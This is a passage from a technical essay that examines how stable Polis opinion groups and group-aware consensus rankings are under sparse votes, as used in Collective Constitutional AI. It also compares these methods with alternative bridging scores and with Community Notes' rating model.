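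Polis gets little of this benefit during a conversation because it starts each update from the previous centres, so it rarely moves to a different solution. The groups on the screen can look steady even if fresh starts would produce different groups.

Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) showed that the number of people near the boundaries limits how unstable a grouping can be. If a boundary runs through an empty region, few people switch groups when it moves slightly. With two opinion groups on Polis, the boundary usually runs near the centre of the map, where people who have cast few votes gather, so they are the most likely to change groups.

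The DataScience+ blog tutorial *Your clusters are stable. That doesn't mean they are real* uses expert ratings of 1,310 coffees to demonstrate the problem. K-means sorted the coffees into three groups with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.96, well above the threshold for "highly stable". But coffees that scored well on one quality scored well on all, so the groups were low, middle and high sections of a single scale. Clustering 20 artificial datasets with the same size and correlations but no groups gave similarities from 0.91 to 0.98.

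### Spurious groups in voting data

Opinions can also lie along a spectrum, with most people near the middle. Candellone, van Kesteren and colleagues (2024), in *Community detection in bipartite signed networks is highly dependent on parameter choice*, tested whether grouping methods would split such a population into camps that don't exist.

Simulated people voted on news stories. Each person and each story had a position on an ideological scale. People voted for stories close to their own position, voted against distant ones, and abstained on those in between. In some simulations, people's positions clustered around one point, so the correct answer was a single group. In others, they clustered around two points. The stories' positions also formed either one cluster or two.

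The researchers tested two methods that group people who tend to agree: SPONGE, where the analyst chooses the number of groups, and community-spinglass, where the analyst chooses how heavily to weigh agreement and disagreement. They measured accuracy as the share of pairs of people that a method correctly put together or kept apart.

They ran the tests at two levels of sparsity. In the sparse version, people voted on about 1.5% of stories, as on Menéame, a Spanish news-sharing site. When there really were two groups, both methods classified over 75% of pairs correctly. When there was only one, the results depended heavily on the settings. Community-spinglass correctly found one group if it was set to strongly penalise disagreement within a group. SPONGE did badly when the stories fell into two camps and the analyst asked for several groups, because it divided people by which camp they were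 slightly closer to.

That result matters for public input because the organisers choose the opening statements. If they choose statements from two opposing camps, moderate participants may look like two camps as well.

The dense version matched the US House of Representatives, where members vote on about 93% of bills. Both methods did worse than in the sparse version, and SPONGE failed almost completely when there was only one real group, so a fuller vote matrix doesn't remove the problem. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of missing votes, because whether simulated people left a vote blank depended on their opinions, and the two versions also had different shares of votes for and against.

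On real data, the two methods grouped Menéame's 11,628 users differently. Depending on its settings, community-spinglass produced either one group of over 10,000 people and a much smaller one, or three large groups of roughly 6,000, 3,000 and 2,000. When each method found two main groups, both of SPONGE's groups fell inside the largest group from community-spinglass. But in the House, both methods recovered the political parties in most years across a range of settings.

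Candellone and colleagues did not test Polis or k-means, so the error rates they report don't apply to either. But Polis has the same weakness as SPONGE when SPONGE is set to two or more groups, because it has to divide people even when the correct number of groups is one. K-means also looks for compact groups and, as *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) notes, does not check whether gaps separate them.

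### Tests for having no groups at all

To find out whether any groups exist, an analyst can compare the real data with artificial data that have none. The DataScience+ tutorial did this with the silhouette coefficient:

| Data | Silhouette | Range in 20 datasets without groups |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee ratings | 0.30 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Body measurements of three penguin species | 0.45 | 0.25 to 0.29 |

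By a common rule of thumb, both silhouette scores indicate weak structure. But the score for the penguin data was far above those for its artificial datasets, while the score for the coffee data was barely above those for its own.

The simplest way to make artificial data for a vote matrix is to shuffle the recorded votes on each statement among the people who voted on it, leaving the blanks in place. This removes any link between a person's votes on different statements, but keeps each statement's popularity and how many statements each person voted on. Any groups that Polis then finds come from chance and the pattern of blanks. Von Luxburg describes a similar way of scrambling data to judge whether a stability score is unusually good.

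Shuffling is a weak test, however. If opinions lie along a smooth spectrum, votes on different statements are still related, so the real data will have a higher silhouette score than the shuffled data even if there are no separate groups. A stricter test is to simulate people spread along a single scale, as Candellone and colleagues did, and remove the same votes that are missing from the real data. If the real silhouette score is no higher than the simulated ones, the analyst has no good evidence of separate groups.

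The gap statistic is a standard test that, unlike the silhouette, can return a single group. It compares how tightly the points cluster with how tightly they would cluster if they were spread evenly. In the tutorial, it correctly found one group in artificial data, but it found three in the coffee ratings and five among the three penguin species, so its result isn't conclusive on its own.

The dip test checks whether a distribution has more than one peak. On the first PCA axis, it found clear evidence of multiple peaks for the penguins (p = 0.00002) and none for the coffees (p = 0.85). The test is applied to one axis at a time, so it can miss groups that separate along another.

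Missing votes can also distort the result of the dip test on a Polis map. People with few votes land near the centre, where they can fill a real gap between two camps. Running the test only on people who answered most statements would avoid this, but those people chose to keep voting and may have stronger opinions than everyone else.

### Groups as a useful summary

The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, which describes how Polis forms its groups, states that there is no one "right way" to detect opinion groups. It defends the groups as a simplified picture of a conversation, because nobody can think about thousands of participants and statements at once. It accepts that k-means can find only limited kinds of patterns, but values the method for being predictable and easy to interpret.

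Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, gives this defence a philosophical basis. He distinguishes realist aims, where researchers look for divisions that exist in the world, from constructive aims, where they divide data for a practical purpose. A shop might sort its customers into five types to plan its advertising, even if no gaps separate the types. Opinion groups can likewise be useful without being natural kinds, which are categories that nature itself supposedly marks out, such as chemical elements.

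Hennig also argues that the same people can belong to several real categories, which may not match the groups in a dataset. For example, men and women might answer an attitude survey similarly. Data alone can't determine which division matters, so researchers have to decide what they want to use the groups for and explain that choice.

Organisers who want to find common ground can divide a smooth spectrum of opinion in two and look for statements that both halves accept. This is a reasonable way to stop one side from outvoting the other. They can also choose three groups instead of two if three are easier to explain or protect a minority better.

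Gelauff notes that official reports, news stories and research papers often lead with the number of groups, as though it were a finding about the public. If the groups are only a convenient summary, the software's designers partly chose that number. A report could accurately say that participants were divided into two groups, but it would need further evidence to say that the public is split into two camps.

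Even if opinion groups are only a summary of the votes, they must separate people who disagree about the rules to be useful for bridging. A group that forms because its members stopped voting early does not meet this standard, and neither does one whose membership changes whenever the analyst removes a few participants. The choice of groups also determines whose objections can keep a statement from counting as consensus. Organisers therefore need to justify their choice, which they could do by showing how the result changes with other reasonable groupings.

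Claims that the groups are real need evidence from outside the votes that formed them. Candellone and colleagues recommend such checks and used party membership for the House. In Polis, organisers can collect similar evidence by adding "meta-statements" about the participants themselves, such as "I drive a taxi", which the software leaves out when it forms groups. If most taxi drivers in vTaiwan's conversation about Uber landed in the same group, that would suggest a division that exists outside the software. It wouldn't show how large each side is among the public, because the organisers had specifically invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers.

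## How stable the ranking of consensus statements is

Polis ranks statements by how much support they have in every opinion group. If the groups change, the ranking can change, even when the votes stay the same. Sparse votes add error because each statement needs a separate estimate for each group.

### The group-aware consensus formula

For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a random member agrees with the statement:

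estimated agreement = (agree votes in the group + 1) ÷ (all votes in the group + 2)

Group-aware consensus (GAC) is the product of these estimates across all groups. Small and colleagues include passes in the vote total, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, which describes the same score under another name, explains that the added 1 and 2 smooth out estimates based on few votes. They act as two imaginary votes in each group, one agreeing and one not agreeing. If nobody in a group has voted on a statement, the estimate is one half.

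These are the scores for three statements in the toy matrix from the first section, with Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan in one group and Eve and Finn in the other:

| Statement | Larger group | Smaller group | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tell the truth | 4/5 | 3/4 | 0.60 |
| 4. Prioritise marginalised communities | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.38 |
| 2. Common good before individual rights | 5/6 | 1/4 | 0.21 |

Neither Eve nor Finn voted on statement 4, so the formula assumes a 50% chance that each of them would agree.

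In Collective Constitutional AI, consensus scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. Huang and colleagues went down the ranking until they had 95 ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. With two groups, a statement reaches that score if about 85% of each group agrees.

### The effect of adding a group

Because the formula multiplies numbers below 1, scores fall as the number of groups rises:

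| Number of groups | Score if 85% of every group agrees | Agreement needed in every group to score 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.52 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 94% |

A score of 0.7 therefore means something different in a conversation with two groups than in one with five. The number of groups is also uncertain. When Gelauff recomputed it from the final votes, it rose more often than it fell.

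Splitting a group can change the ranking because it lowers some scores by a larger proportion than others. Each group contributes one factor to the product, so the split group's opinion counts twice. Suppose 90% of group A and 90% of group B agree with one statement, while 97% of A and 80% of B agree with another. The first scores 0.81 and the second 0.78. If the software splits A into two groups with identical views, the first statement's score drops to 0.73 and the second's to 0.75, so the second ranks higher.

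Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, measured the effect of regrouping participants while checking their code on BG2050 Volunteers, a real conversation with 371 statements. Their scores matched the official ones almost exactly when they used the groups exported from Polis. But when they formed new groups from the same votes, imitating Polis's method as closely as they could, one statement's score changed by 0.565, over half the length of the scale.

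The researchers compared their ranking with Polis's using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of statements in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. The result was 0.773, so about 11% of pairs were in opposite order. No votes had gone missing between the two calculations. The main difference was that Polis had updated its groups as votes arrived, while the researchers formed theirs in one go.

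### Sampling error near the cut-off

If people in both groups voted equally often, the average statement in Collective Constitutional AI had about 90 votes from the larger group and 49 from the smaller one. Suppose 85% of each group really agrees with a statement, so that its true score is at the cut-off. The standard error of each estimate is then:

- larger group: √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 90) = 3.8 points
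- smaller group: √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 49) = 5.1 points

The score is a product, so its relative standard error is the square root of the sum of its factors' squared relative errors. That is 7.5% of the score, or 0.054. The 95% range is about two standard errors either way, from 0.62 to 0.83. This calculation treats the groups as fixed and the voters as a random sample of each group, so it leaves out error from clustering and self-selection.

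The median score of 0.70 is less than half a standard error below the cut-off. A statement with a true score of 0.70 would still clear the cut-off in about one of every three new sets of votes. A statement would need a true score of about 0.82, or 91% agreement in both groups, to clear it almost every time.

Many Polis conversations have fewer votes. For a statement with 79 votes, the median in Gelauff's data, the same calculation gives a range of 0.58 to 0.86.

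### Ten votes can be enough

Statements submitted late may have very few votes. A statement with six agree votes from one group, four from the other and no opposition scores (7 ÷ 8) × (5 ÷ 6) = 0.729, just above the cut-off. If 75% of each group would agree with it, its true score would be 0.56, but there would still be about a 6% chance that its first ten voters all agreed.

The score also depends on which groups those ten people belong to:

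| Ten agree votes, split between two groups | GAC |
|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.73 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.73 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.71 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.68 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.61 |
| 10 and 0 | 0.46 |

Smoothing gives some protection against high scores based on very few votes. Without the added votes, one agree vote in each group would give a perfect score, whereas with them a statement needed at least ten votes to reach 0.723. But this protection is weak compared with the uncertainty in ten votes, and smoothing also slightly lowers the scores of statements with plenty of data. If the two groups cast 90 and 49 votes and 85% of voters in each agree, the smoothed score is 0.704. A statement with ten votes can therefore make the list ahead of one with 85% support and many more votes.

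Smoothing can also keep a good statement off the list if it was submitted late. If everyone in both groups would agree with a statement but only eight people saw it, it cannot qualify. An organiser could avoid both errors by setting a minimum number of votes per group and collecting more votes on any statement that falls short.

### The bias from choosing the top scores

Some statements score highly partly because the people who happened to vote on them were unusually favourable. Choosing the top-scoring statements favours these over equally good ones with less favourable voters, so the chosen statements' scores are too high on average. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) traces it to work by Smith and Winkler, who showed in 2006 that it affects estimates for selected options.

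Suppose 200 statements all have a true score of 0.70 and a standard error of 0.055, and an organiser picks the top half. Their average observed score will be about 0.74, but if people voted again it would fall to 0.70. This overestimate is smaller when the true scores differ. If they followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, the top half would be overestimated by only about 0.015 on average. Smoothing happens to lower a typical score near the cut-off by a similar amount, but the reduction doesn't depend on how many statements the organiser chose from, so it isn't a proper correction.

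Ordinary margins of error don't account for this selection. In *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, Zrnic and Fithian (2024) developed a correction for the best of several candidates that extends to the top k, which is closer to what a constitution needs. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) add some randomness to the choice of winners. They report that this method picks winners almost as well as taking the top k and gives shorter confidence intervals than existing methods.

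The method requires scores that behave roughly like averages in large samples. Group-aware consensus (GAC) scores meet this requirement if the groups stay fixed, but they can jump when the number of groups changes.

How much the bias matters depends on the organiser's aim. *Valuing Winners* distinguishes picking the best option from estimating how good the chosen option is, and finds that the right correction depends on which the decision-maker wants. An organiser who only needs a list can tolerate inflated scores if the right statements are on it, but one who publishes the scores as evidence of public support needs to correct them.

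### Scores that use many groupings

Blair and colleagues argue that GAC's main problem is its reliance on a single grouping, and they propose scores that need no clustering. To score a statement, their method uses each other statement to split participants into those who agree with it and those who don't. It measures support for the scored statement on each side, then averages the results over all the splits.

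Let w be the share of participants on one side of a split, and let a₁ and a₂ be the statement's support on that side and the other. The first score, pairwise disagreement, is:

pairwise disagreement for one split = 4 × (w × a₁) × ((1 − w) × a₂)

This counts pairs of supporters on opposite sides of the split. Blair and colleagues prove that the average over all splits measures how much the statement's supporters disagree with each other on everything else. A statement therefore scores well if many people support it and those people otherwise vote differently from each other.

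The second score, the p-mean, is a weighted average of the support on the two sides:

p-mean for one split = (w × a₁ᵖ + (1 − w) × a₂ᵖ)^(1/p)

The setting p controls how much the less supportive side matters. With p = 1, the score is overall support. As p falls, the lower rate counts for more, and at minus infinity the score is the lower of the two rates. Blair and colleagues used minus infinity in their main experiments. Remesh, another online deliberation platform, also takes the lowest rate, but usually across groups that organisers define in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians.

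The formulas embody different ideas of common ground. Take 70 people on one side, 30 on the other, and two statements with 60 supporters each:

| Supporters on each side | Product of the rates | Pairwise disagreement | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 of 70 and 18 of 30 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 30 of 70 and 30 of 30 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

GAC multiplies the rates, which favours the second statement even though most of the larger side does not support it. Taking the lower rate instead favours the first. Real statements may rarely be this lopsided. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) reports that the lower rate closely tracked the product in Polis data with two opinion groups. With two groups, the choice of groups may therefore affect the ranking more than the choice of formula.

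Averaging over many splits can dilute a small group's objection. In the invented population described earlier, statement X has 80% support overall but only 20% in group C, a tenth of the people, while statement Y has 70% in every group. GAC puts Y first if the software finds C. If one in ten statements separates C from everyone else and the rest divide all three groups evenly, X's p-mean score is 0.74 (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8), compared with 0.70 for Y, so X wins. Pairwise disagreement also puts X first. GAC gives C close to a veto, but only if the clustering step identifies C. The alternatives don't depend on that step, but they don't give C this protection.

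The mix of statements also matters more, because every statement defines a split and five versions of the same idea count five times. Blair and colleagues rely on moderation to remove irrelevant statements and suggest giving less weight to platitudes.

### Deleting votes from complete ballots

To test how well each score works when votes are missing, Blair and colleagues needed complete data. They used approval ballots from two French presidential elections, in which voters could approve several candidates. The 2002 data cover 2,597 voters and 16 candidates, and the 2007 data cover 2,836 voters and 12 candidates.

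The scores produced different rankings even on the complete ballots. In 2007, pairwise disagreement and the p-mean both ranked François Bayrou, a centrist with 47% approval, first, while GAC ranked him 11th out of 12. In 2002, GAC and the p-mean ranked Jean-Pierre Chevènement first, while pairwise disagreement ranked Lionel Jospin first.

The researchers then deleted votes until between 5% and 95% remained, in steps of five points. They did this in two ways:

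- **Random deletion** kept each vote with the same probability, so the missing votes were missing completely at random (MCAR).
- **Simulated routing** used Polis's priority formula to choose which candidates each voter would see, so candidates with more approval tended to keep more votes.

They ran 20 trials for each combination of election, deletion method and observation rate. In each trial, they recomputed all three rankings and compared each one with the ranking the same score produced from the complete ballots.

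Under random deletion, the rankings from pairwise disagreement and the p-mean stayed close to the originals, but GAC's ranking deteriorated noticeably once fewer than half the votes remained. Under simulated routing, the first two measures' rankings again stayed close to the originals. At low observation rates, GAC's tau was negative in both elections, so its ranking was closer to the reverse of the original than to the original. Blair and colleagues point out that the median observation rate in a public collection of Polis datasets is 15.5%, well inside the range where GAC did badly.

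They also checked how often each score still picked its original winner. Pairwise disagreement did best overall. The p-mean clearly beat GAC in 2007, but the two were about equal in 2002. Changing p had little effect on the stability of the full ranking.

GAC performed closer to the alternatives on three smaller datasets of 60 to 82 voters, two from groups in a poster competition and one from a group choosing university tutorials. The alternatives still did better overall, and in one poster group GAC often failed to recover its original winner.

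These results show how stable the rankings are, not whether they are correct. The researchers compared each score with its own complete ranking, so a rule that always listed candidates alphabetically would get a perfect result. The p-mean with p = 1 is the approval rate, which is easy to estimate from sparse votes but doesn't measure bridging.

### The seven-vote filter in the French test

Blair and colleagues included Polis's seven-vote filter. On a platform with hundreds of statements, most people can pass it easily. But a voter in the French data could cast at most 12 or 16 votes even before any deletion. If the researchers applied the filter after deleting votes at random, this is how many voters would have remained:

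| Votes kept | 2002 (16 candidates) | 2007 (12 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | almost all | 95% |
| 50% | 77% | 39% |
| 30% | 18% | 4% |
| 15% | 0.6% (about 15 people) | 0.07% (about 2 people) |

At a 15% observation rate, GAC would have had only 15 people to divide into opinion groups in one election and two people in the other. Simulated routing could leave even fewer. If it gave every voter the same number of candidates, nobody would have reached seven votes until the observation rate was 44% in 2002 or 58% in 2007.

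The paper describes the filter as part of its GAC calculation, but neither the main text nor the appendix reports how many voters remained or whether the researchers relaxed the rule at low rates. GAC's decline below 50% coincides with the point where the filter would start removing most voters. Pairwise disagreement and the p-mean don't have this filter, so they could use every remaining vote. Rerunning the experiment without the filter would show how much of the gap it caused.

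Smoothing may explain the negative correlations. It gives a candidate with no votes an approval rate of one half in each group, and even Bayrou had less than 50% approval. Suppose a popular candidate has many votes and 40% approval in each of two groups. That candidate scores about 0.16 (0.4 × 0.4), while an unpopular candidate whom routing never shows to the remaining voters scores 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). Because routing favours popular candidates, smoothing would tend to push unpopular ones above them. Blair and colleagues instead suggest that clustering becomes unreliable when votes are sparse, which could scramble a ranking but wouldn't obviously reverse it.

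Most statements about AI behaviour get more than 50% agreement. In Collective Constitutional AI, the median score of 0.70 corresponds to about 84% agreement in each group. Smoothing pulls agreement toward 50%, so it lowers the score of a typical statement with few votes, which makes this kind of reversal unlikely.

### From 16 candidates to 275 statements

Even without the filter, a 15% observation rate means something very different in the two settings. The figures below assume that votes are missing at random:

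| | 2002 ballots, 15% kept | Collective Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates or statements | 16 | 275 |
| Votes per person | 2.4 | 38 |
| Votes two people have in common | 0.4 | 5 |
| Votes per candidate or statement | 390 | 139 |
| People who voted on both of any two | 58 | 19 |

Clustering had far less data to use in the French test because it compares people. The test was easier for the alternatives, which compare candidates or statements. With 275 statements, the alternatives would have to estimate support on each side of a split from 19 people. If 85% of participants agree with the statement that defines the split, only about three of those 19 would be on the other side. Averaging over 274 splits removes much of the noise, but taking the lower of two noisy rates biases the result downward. For a statement with 85% true support on both sides, the expected lower rate is about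 76% when three people represent the smaller side, even if the rate on the larger side is known exactly.

The French experiments therefore don't show that GAC's ranking collapses at 14% in a project with hundreds of statements, or that the alternatives would stay as stable there. The BG2050 comparison is better evidence for such projects because it used a real Polis conversation with 371 statements. Changing only the choice of groups reordered the statements substantially, with a tau of 0.773, but came nowhere near reversing the ranking.

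Blair and colleagues also applied the scores to a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, in which 339 voters cast 15.7% of the possible votes on 54 statements. A different statement ranked first under each score. The p-mean's top statement said that no business should pay less than a livable wage, GAC's predicted that customers would have to pay more, and pairwise disagreement's called the policy an imperfect but good start on inequality. Because the missing votes are unknown, this example cannot show which score was right.

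A more informative test would start with a conversation in which people voted on a large share of a long list of statements, then delete votes until only 14% of the possible votes remain. Organisers whose data is already that sparse can run a partial version by deleting half their votes. If the list of consensus statements changes a lot between 14% and 7%, there is little reason to think it had settled by 14%.

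### Where the grouping hardly matters

Statements with very high overall support are much less vulnerable to these problems. Suppose 96% of participants agree with a statement and the software divides them 65/35. The score is lowest if all the dissenters are in the smaller group, where they would be 11% of the members (0.04 ÷ 0.35). Everyone in the larger group then agrees, and the score is still 0.89. The same calculation for other levels of support gives:

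| Overall agreement | Lowest score for any 65/35 split | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 85% | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| 75% | 0.29 | 0.62 |

A statement with just over 90% agreement passes the 0.723 cut-off no matter how the software divides people into two groups of these sizes. At 85%, whether it passes depends on the grouping. At 75%, it can't pass, but one grouping can give it more than twice the score of another.

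High support also gives some protection against missing votes that depend on opinion. By the odds formula given earlier, if supporters were twice as likely to vote as everyone else, 96% observed agreement would mean 92% true agreement. The lowest possible score would then be 0.78, still above the cut-off.

The guarantee weakens if one group is small. If a group with 10% of the participants contained all the dissenters, the statement with 96% support would score only 0.60. A bridging score should be this low if the group is real, but as shown earlier, small groups are often the least stable.

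Huang and colleagues report low polarisation in their project, which suggests that many statements had broad support. Their polarisation index is 1 minus the gap between the shares of agree and disagree votes, and its median was 0.25. If nobody passed, about 87.5% of voters were on one side of the median statement. A statement with that much agreement could score as low as 0.64 if participants were split into groups of 65% and 35%. Regrouping participants could therefore have substantially lowered the score of a typical statement, but not the scores of the most popular ones.

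### Resampling the whole pipeline

Organisers can estimate the combined effect of sampling error and unstable groups with a bootstrap, a form of resampling that treats the participants as a stand-in for the population. For a project like Collective Constitutional AI, it would work like this:

1. Draw 1,002 participants at random from the original 1,002, allowing repeats, and keep each person's votes and blanks together. On average, about 37% of the original participants will be absent from a draw.
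2. Repeat the entire analysis, including the seven-vote filter, the filling of blanks, the opinion map and the choice of how many groups to form.
3. Calculate the GAC scores and select statements by the original rule.
4. Do this 1,000 times and report how often each statement makes the list.

As far as this test can show, a statement selected in 98% of the draws is secure in its place, while one selected in 55% could almost as easily have been left out, even if its published rank seems safe. The organisers could also report how often each number of groups appeared.

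The selection rule should fix the number of ideas or statements, not the cut-off score. A draw that produces four groups lowers every score, so a fixed cut-off of 0.723 could remove most of the list. Researchers could label the ideas in all 275 statements once and reuse the labels, since counting ideas by hand 1,000 times is impractical.

Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, agree that contested rankings should come with a measure of their reliability, but show that the standard bootstrap can give wrong answers when items are nearly tied. Suppose two statements have equal true support, but chance puts one ahead by 0.04 in the original votes. Every bootstrap draw resamples those votes, so the method treats the gap as real and selects the leading statement too often. Near-ties are probably common in a list of 275 statements with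 a cut-off so close to the median.

Their remedy is to draw fewer people each time, say 300 instead of 1,002, so that the extra noise in each draw outweighs small accidental gaps. The result depends on the number drawn, so organisers should try several sizes. Smaller draws also leave less data for clustering, which can make the groups look less stable than they are at full size. Even where the standard bootstrap fails, Hall and Miller find that it often identifies the right range of possible ranks.

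They also suggest resampling each item separately in some problems. That wouldn't work here, because it would break the links between a person's votes on different statements, and the opinion groups are built from those links. It is better to resample whole units of related data. Gelauff does this when comparing many Polis conversations, by resampling whole conversations instead of individual votes.

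Nobody can recover Polis's live groups exactly from an export, so analysts should regroup the participants and recompute the original list from those new groups before comparing it with the bootstrap lists. Otherwise, they could mistake the difference between Polis's clustering procedure and their own for sampling error.

Huang and colleagues recommend testing how much their results depend on the choice of method. They published the anonymised votes and the code they used to build the constitution, so other researchers can run this bootstrap on the 2023 project.

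The bootstrap resamples only people who took part, and it keeps their missing votes missing. If opponents of a statement tended to leave without voting, they are underrepresented in every draw, and the statement can appear on the consensus list in all 1,000 draws. Analysts can test how much this matters by lowering the observed agreement before calculating the scores. If supporters were twice as likely to vote as everyone else, 85% observed agreement in both groups would mean 74% true agreement, and the score would fall from 0.72 to 0.55, well below the range of 0.62 to 0.83 that sampling error alone would produce.

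## What Community Notes shows about bridging with few ratings

Community Notes is the fact-checking system on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. This bridging rule replaced a simple majority rule in March 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026).

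X keeps collecting ratings after its first decision about a note, so researchers can compare early decisions with later evidence, whereas a Polis conversation usually closes with votes still missing. X also publishes the ratings and the code. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) counts about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people on 2.2 million notes in the data for 2021 to 2025.

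Community Notes has about 0.006% of all possible ratings, while Collective Constitutional AI had 14% of all possible votes. The difference in usable data per item is much smaller, since an average note has about 84 ratings and an average statement in the AI project had about 139 votes. But the most active 20% of raters supply about 80% of the ratings on X. People also choose which notes to rate, and they return to notes about the same authors more often than chance would predict. The absent ratings may therefore be missing not at random (MNAR).

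### The rating model

X codes the three answers as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts each rating with this formula:

rating = overall mean + rater tendency + note quality + (rater position × note position)

- **Overall mean** is the general level of ratings across the system.
- **Rater tendency** is how generous or harsh a person is with every note.
- **Note quality** is how helpful people find the note once the other terms are accounted for. X bases its decision mainly on this number.
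- **Rater position and note position** place people and notes on a single scale, which mostly reflects politics. The product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

Suppose the overall mean is 0.17, a note has a quality of 0.3 and a position of 0.5, and two raters each have a tendency of 0.1. The predicted rating is 0.87 for a rater whose position is 0.6 (0.17 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) and 0.27 for one whose position is −0.6. In the model, the whole gap comes from the raters' politics, so it doesn't change the note's quality.

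The software estimates all the terms together from the ratings, without labels for which side each person is on. Unlike group-aware consensus (GAC), it doesn't sort people into groups, so a score can't jump because the number of groups changed.

### The penalty on note quality

The software looks for values that make the following total as small as possible:

total = squared prediction errors + 0.15 × (squared mean, tendencies and qualities) + 0.03 × (squared positions)

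The penalties keep the estimates near zero unless the ratings justify larger ones. Because the penalty on quality is five times the penalty on position, the model tends to attribute support to politics when either explanation would fit. If a note's first ten supporters are all on one side, its quality estimate rises only a little. *Be verified*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the system's original paper presented the heavier penalty on quality as risk aversion.

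X's main model publishes a note if its quality is at least 0.40, its position is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, works out what the penalty means for a note with k ratings:

quality = average × k ÷ (k + 8.97)

Here, the average is what remains of each rating after subtracting the overall mean, the rater's tendency and the product of the positions. The penalty has the same effect as giving every note about nine imaginary ratings of zero. The number of real ratings a note needs therefore depends on how far its average is above the bar:

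| Average | Ratings needed to reach 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9 |
| 0.60 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 36 |
| 0.45 | 72 |
| 0.42 | 180 |

This is stricter than the smoothing in GAC because all of X's imaginary ratings count against the note, while one of GAC's two imaginary votes in each group is favourable.

Oddly, the penalty also means that a favourable rating can lower a note's quality. A note with 36 ratings and an average of 0.50 has a quality of 0.4003, just above the threshold. If the next rater is mildly favourable and adds 0.3, the quality falls to 0.398 and the note no longer qualifies. Under GAC, an extra agree vote always raises the score if the groups stay the same.

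### Published notes that lose their status

X recalculates notes' scores about every hour and can withdraw a published note until its status locks, normally two weeks after the note was written. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) analyzes 437,396 notes and 35 million ratings from late 2022 to July 2024. X accepted 43,782 of the notes (10%) as common ground and published them, but 13,202 of those (30.2%) later lost their "helpful" status. Notes on posts about politics or health, and on posts by accounts with many followers, were more likely to lose that status.

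The researchers tracked ratings for four hours before and after publication. The number of ratings rose by 39% when a note appeared. It rose by 90% for notes that later disappeared and by 17% for those that lasted. The researchers don't report how long the notes stayed up.

Chuai and colleagues compared each rater's past ratings with those of the note's author to find out who was responsible. Raters who usually agreed with the author supplied 26.5% of the ratings in the eight-hour window, and those who usually disagreed supplied 7.9%. After publication, raters who usually agreed with the author rated notes more favourably, and those who usually disagreed rated them less favourably. Both changes were larger for notes that later disappeared. When the researchers reran the algorithm without the post-publication ratings from raters who usually disagreed with the author, the estimated quality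 of the notes that had disappeared rose substantially.

Chuai and colleagues conclude that polarised or strategic rating matters more than poor notes. They point out that even the lost notes drew more favourable than unfavourable ratings after they appeared. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a note needs an average well above zero to stay up, and the model attributes much of the support from the author's own side to politics. Removing a note's critics would also raise almost any score, and bridging systems are meant to take those critics into account. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate individual bias, ordinary partisan disagreement and manipulation with their data.

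Some losses would occur even if nobody changed their behaviour. X checks each note repeatedly and publishes it the first time its score passes the threshold. This is more likely to happen when recent raters are unusually favourable, so later ratings tend to pull the score back down. This is the winner's curse again, but here it comes from checking one note repeatedly rather than choosing among many statements.

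A few very active people also affect the results. When Nudo and colleagues removed the ten most active raters and reran the algorithm, 4,587 of 152,565 published notes (3%) lost their published status. They also found the most active raters more politically polarised than the rest. But removing anyone's ratings leaves some notes with fewer ratings, which puts those notes at a disadvantage under the penalty. The researchers didn't compare the result with removing the same number of ratings at random, so it's unclear how much of the loss came from these ten people's opinions. Coordinated rating also makes the results less stable. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes Telegram channels that urged subscribers to vote notes down.

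### Notes that never get enough ratings

Using a reconstruction of X's main model, Laprevotte found 529,847 unpublished notes that passed every other main check but scored below 0.40 on quality. For 178,783 of these (33.7%), the average was already at least 0.40, so the note would qualify if it received enough further ratings like those it already had.

X labels these notes "Needs more ratings", but most were unlikely to get more, so the label was in practice a rejection. Among notes at least 180 days old, 44% had received no more ratings from established raters after the first day, and 69% had received none after the third.

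An average based on eight ratings can be above 0.40 by luck, so we can't conclude that a third of the notes had real cross-party support.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if its evidence is at least as strong as that behind notes X has already accepted. The rule summarises each note with eight numbers, four for each side of the political scale: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of ratings from people far from the centre. X would publish a note if it met these conditions:

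1. It matches or beats at least five previously published notes on all eight numbers.
2. No note that X has rated unhelpful matches or beats it on all eight.
3. Its total support is equivalent to about eight typical ratings.
4. It would still meet the other conditions after one more strongly negative rating from either side.

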